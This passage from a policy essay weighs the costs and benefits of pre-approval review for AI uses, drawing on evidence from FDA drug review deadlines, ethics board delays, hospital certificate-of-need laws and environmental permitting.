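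Research on drug approval suggests that both delay and haste can lead to deaths. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines for its reviews. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the resulting earlier approvals had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. Also in 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before the deadlines had more safety problems afterwards than other drugs did. More staff can make reviews faster without making them careless, but a deadline alone may encourage hasty approvals.

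Review by ethics boards can be slow even when the risk is low. Lee Green and colleagues reported in 2006 on an observational study that needed approval at 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286, and took up about 4,680 hours of the team's staff time. Since the study was the same everywhere, its risks cannot explain most of the variation. Federal rules now require many multi-site American studies to use a single board. Twenty towns that wanted the same fraud model could face a similar problem if each had its own reviewers.

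None of these delays applies directly to AI, because a railway or a drug stays much the same while reviewers study it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If a review took 2.2 years, most of its test results would describe a model that nobody used any more.

A slow review could also cost as much as a refusal if a useful model would be obsolete by the time reviewers approved it and its replacement had to start the review again. In the invented example, this would raise the cost of delay from £0.5m to £10m and the break-even share from 13% to 49%.

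Reviewers could avoid much of this by approving a use of AI instead of a particular version of a model. The question of whether a town should score its claimants does not change every time a vendor updates the software, but the error rates might change, so the agency would have to test them again quickly for each significant update.

### Hospitals that must prove a need

In most American states, a company that wants to open a hospital, or sometimes just buy a scanner, must first get a certificate of need from a state agency. New York began requiring these certificates in 1964, and Congress pushed other states to follow in the 1970s. Legislators feared that hospitals would build too much and pass the cost on to patients and insurers. Congress dropped the policy in 1986, but 35 states and the District of Columbia still had such laws in January 2024.

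Certificate-of-need laws are the closest large-scale test of reviewing whether something is needed. *What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviews the evidence. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members may benefit from the laws, funded the work.

Reported fees vary widely by state. Submitting a billion-dollar project would cost $500 in Connecticut and $2m in Massachusetts, though Connecticut can now also bill applicants for consultants. Formal reviews take at least 60 days in nearly all the states, and many take more than 100.

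The most relevant finding for AI is that existing hospitals can often oppose a competitor's application. Of the 38 states with these or similar laws, 32 let outsiders intervene. A study of Kentucky applications from January 2019 to May 2023 found that officials refused 57% of opposed applications that went through formal review, compared with 16% of unopposed ones. Decisions took an average of 10.2 months for opposed applications and 5.4 months for the others.

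Opposition did not necessarily cause all of this difference. Hospitals may have chosen to fight the weakest or most complicated applications. But refusal rates can understate competitors' influence. In West Virginia, officials refused only 4% of applications, while applicants withdrew another 17% because competitors opposed them.

The laws seem to reduce the number of competing facilities, but Courtemanche and Garuccio found little evidence that the laws raise prices or hospital profits. This may be because they also stop existing hospitals from expanding, and because insurers and the government help set prices. For operations that only hospitals perform, most studies find that the laws either don't affect quality or harm it. The evidence is more favourable for outpatient surgery, possibly because officials keep unsafe clinics out.

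*Certificate of need laws* (Conover and Bailey, 2020) draws on 90 articles to estimate that the laws produced a total of $3.6 billion of benefits and $3.9 billion of costs in 2008, for a net loss of $302 million. The 90% range runs from a net gain of about $3.6 billion to a net loss of about $6 billion. The paper puts the chance that benefits exceed costs at 54%, but its overall estimate is still a loss because the potential losses are larger than the potential gains.

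The estimate has other weaknesses. Conover and Bailey stopped searching the literature in 2010, relied mostly on heart surgery for their evidence about deaths, and estimated the national cost of compliance from one state's figures. After about half a century of these laws, researchers still can't say confidently whether the laws do more good than harm. A new AI review should therefore collect data from the start, ideally by introducing the review in some places before others.

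A legislator can learn little about AI from the effects on prices and deaths, because hospitals work in an unusual market. The lesson about the incentive to obstruct a rival is easier to apply to AI. A vendor that already sells a fraud model to forty agencies could tell reviewers that nobody needs another one. Reviewers would still have to consider existing products as alternatives, but they could require the vendor to support its objection with test results. Claimants should have at least as much opportunity to be heard as competitors do.

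Governments can also use reviews to favour some industries over others. Gerard (2026), in *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum’s DOI*, reports that the Trump administration has kept its promise of quicker environmental permits, except for wind and solar power. An AI reviewer who answers to a minister could similarly review one company's model faster than another's. Published deadlines and reasons would at least make the difference visible.

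### Projects that move elsewhere

A developer may take a refused project elsewhere, as with the data centre that Tucson rejected. Courtemanche and Garuccio suggest that certificate-of-need laws may similarly push health-care investment into less regulated services or areas.

The break-even rule counts a harmful project that goes ahead elsewhere as caught only if the harm is smaller there or falls on people whom the reviewer has no duty to protect. If half of the refused projects moved and did just as much harm, the effective share of harm that reviewers prevented would fall from 60% to 30%, and the break-even share of unwarranted proposals would rise from 13% to 25%. A national government might ignore harm abroad, but not a model that reached its own citizens over the internet.

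Good projects can leave as well. If a country refuses a useful model and the company moves it abroad, people elsewhere still benefit, so the world loses less than the country that refused it. That country may lose the jobs and tax revenue while its residents go on using the product.

Relocation is least likely for the systems with the strongest case for review, those that public bodies use on people who can't go elsewhere. A town can buy its fraud model from abroad, but it still has to score its claimants within its own jurisdiction. The developer of a general-purpose model has more choice about where to train and release it. A country could still bar its own agencies from using the model, but it would need agreements with other countries to stop the developer from building it.
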